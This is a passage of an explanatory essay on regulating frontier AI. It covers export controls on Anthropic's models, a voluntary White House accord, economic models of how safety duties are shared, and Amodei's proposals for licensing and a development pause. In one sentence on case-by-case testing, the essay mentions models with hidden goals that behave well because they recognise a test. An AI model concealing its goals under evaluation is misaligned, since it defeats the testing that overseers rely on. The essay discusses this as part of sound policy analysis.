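Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to new models before release, share information about jailbreaks and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for later models too. He also said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although Congress had never passed a law requiring approval.

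The two-error rule could justify a suspension like this. Blocking a safe model for 18 days does much less harm than blocking it permanently, so a fairly small chance of serious danger would be enough reason to suspend it, provided officials used the time to investigate. The new filters suggest that they did. But the government published no estimate of the danger, and if Anthropic was right about the marginal risk, the suspension prevented little harm and left every customer without the models.

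The procedure was worse than the result. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from the usual rules for court review of government agencies, so a company has little chance of challenging one quickly. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designations. Written reasons and an appeal would have made it easier to test whether the order was retaliation, which the court fight alone doesn't prove. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

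### What the White House accord leaves voluntary

The government has since relied mostly on cooperation. According to Harris and Cho, an executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework for government and industry to evaluate frontier models. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

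Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company can leave it, and no law requires a signatory to follow its auditor's advice or hold back a model the auditor considers dangerous. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

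### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A binding rule can also achieve less than intended if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies, and the two agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist adds safety work of its own.

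In the simplest version, their profits are:

developer = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Each unit of final safety earns revenue r, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Each company's costs grow faster than the amount of safety work it does, and the constants c₀ and c₁ set the scale of those costs. The table shows what happens if r is 2, both cost constants are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

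| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each do some safety work because safer products sell better. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.9, the developer can stop its own safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the final product is less safe than it would be without the rule, and the developer has shifted nearly all the cost of safety work to the specialist.

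A minimum between 0.75 and 1 has this effect here. A minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, and one somewhat above 1 makes the product safer. Rules for both companies can do better still. Each company's safety work also earns money for the other, so both do too little without rules. The rules assure each company that the other will do its part. In the last row, the product is safer and both companies earn more.

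Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in a version where companies also invest in performance. With one developer and three specialists, setting a minimum level of safety for the specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the developer avoided this. Their result depends on the developer doing some safety work without being required to, and on customers paying for safety. It therefore applies more to chatbots that give bad medical advice than to rare catastrophes, for which a developer may have little commercial reason to prepare.

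### When to regulate the product instead of fining its users

A regulator may also have to choose between requiring a safer product and penalising the people who use it carelessly. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, 2019) considers this choice for internet-connected devices such as cameras and refrigerators. Hackers have taken over large numbers of these devices to attack websites, but neither the manufacturers nor the owners suffered much. The regulator can make manufacturers build in security, fine the owners of hacked devices, or do both.

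If the manufacturer spends c on security and the owner spends effort worth h, the chance that someone hacks the device is:

e^(−c − kh)

The owner's skill is k. When k is above 1, a dollar's worth of the owner's effort achieves more than a dollar of the manufacturer's spending.

Suppose the regulator wants to cut the risk to 5 per cent. Building in enough security would cost about $3 per device. A skilled owner (k = 3) could achieve the same result with $1 of effort, and a fine of $6.67 would be just enough to persuade them. With a 5 per cent chance of paying the fine, the owner's expected cost would be $1.33. An unskilled owner (k = 0.5) would need $6 of effort and a $40 fine, for an expected cost of $8. The regulator should therefore use fines for skilled owners but require a safer product for unskilled ones.

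Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the policy that prevents the most hacking without reducing the seller's profit below a set level, since industry opposition might block a policy that costs the seller more. They prove that if the owners are all good at security or all bad at it, the best policy needs only one of the two tools. In a mixed market, the best policy may need both, but one tool alone always comes reasonably close to it.

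By the same reasoning, developers and their customers should have different duties. A hospital can control which of its staff use a model better than the developer can, so fining the hospital for giving access carelessly could work. But the hospital can't retrain the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Fines do little to deter a user who can't pay them or expects not to be caught.

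### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei wants Congress to put the main duties on the developers of the most powerful models. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, as the FAA can with an aircraft, but only over those four risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

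His November essay goes further. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article hostile to him, gives a detailed summary of the five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release through a defined legal process.
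- Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at banks.
- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without the required protections, even if they posed no imminent danger.

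The waiting period is a response to the worry that models could soon improve their successors faster than people can check them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and leave liability law in place.

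#### Would the industry capture the regulator?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, calls approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that it would slow the country down and end in regulatory capture, with the regulator serving the companies it oversees (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

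Some people fear that the rules would cost small companies more than large ones. A critic quoted in HotAir says that Anthropic's sample legislation covers models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1 per cent of what today's frontier models use. That seems low for a law about the frontier, but Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. If the legislation keeps those conditions, it would cover few start-ups.

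Testers might also be too friendly with the companies. HotAir argues that people connected to Anthropic fund or staff much of the field that testers would come from. Much of its case is insinuation about private lives, but few people outside the industry can evaluate a frontier model, so testers are likely to share funders with the companies or to have worked for them. A regulator could reduce the problem by using government inspectors, requiring testers to declare their funding publicly, and banning them from moving straight to a company they have tested.

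Critics who want stricter rules also worry about regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that companies would carry on dangerously with an official "stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. The draft would also have let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent, a limit that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a month later. Anthropic could answer Bullock by publicly backing a bill that contains Amodei's proposals.

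#### Could officials get it wrong or abuse the power?

Amodei mentions the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. Until this year he preferred transparency laws, partly because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear. He thinks Mythos Preview has now shown that at least the hacking danger is real.

Westover and Sheffield reply that judging models one by one is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, the test in the earlier table is no better than chance, and a regulator must either permit everything or block everything. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that comes close to blocking everything. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive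 rules. Case-by-case testing looks more defensible for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a computer, than for hidden goals, where a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

Officials could also misuse the power to block a deployment. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who can switch it off. That is a little unfair, given the protections Amodei asked for in June, but he left their details open, and the June export controls show why those details matter.

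Some proposals would leave the decision to a judge. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting the government ask a court to halt a model's development, internal deployment or outside use if other safeguards failed. Under a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If they found one too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

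Requiring a court's approval makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but a model can do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare their arguments. An agency could instead be allowed to stop a model for a few weeks, with written reasons, and need a judge's approval to extend the stop. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest limiting intervention further, to development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and not creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A narrow power is harder to abuse, but it leaves officials unable to act against dangers the law didn't foresee.

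#### What about foreign rivals?

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. HotAir reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. It adds that American companies already rely on Chinese models with public weights, which can be up to 30 times cheaper. A regulator should therefore consider marginal risk, but judge it separately for each dangerous ability, because a close score on a general index doesn't show that two models are equally good at hacking.

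Amodei would respond by trying to keep China further behind. He wants Congress to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres and make it harder to steal or copy American models. Chinese officials have accused him of "fearmongering", and a policy meant to hold China back may make Beijing less willing to agree on shared limits. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of even the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei treats as the usual maximum. The United States could keep a lead of that size through one such delay, but if every new generation of models had to wait, the lead would last only two to four generations unless China slowed down too.
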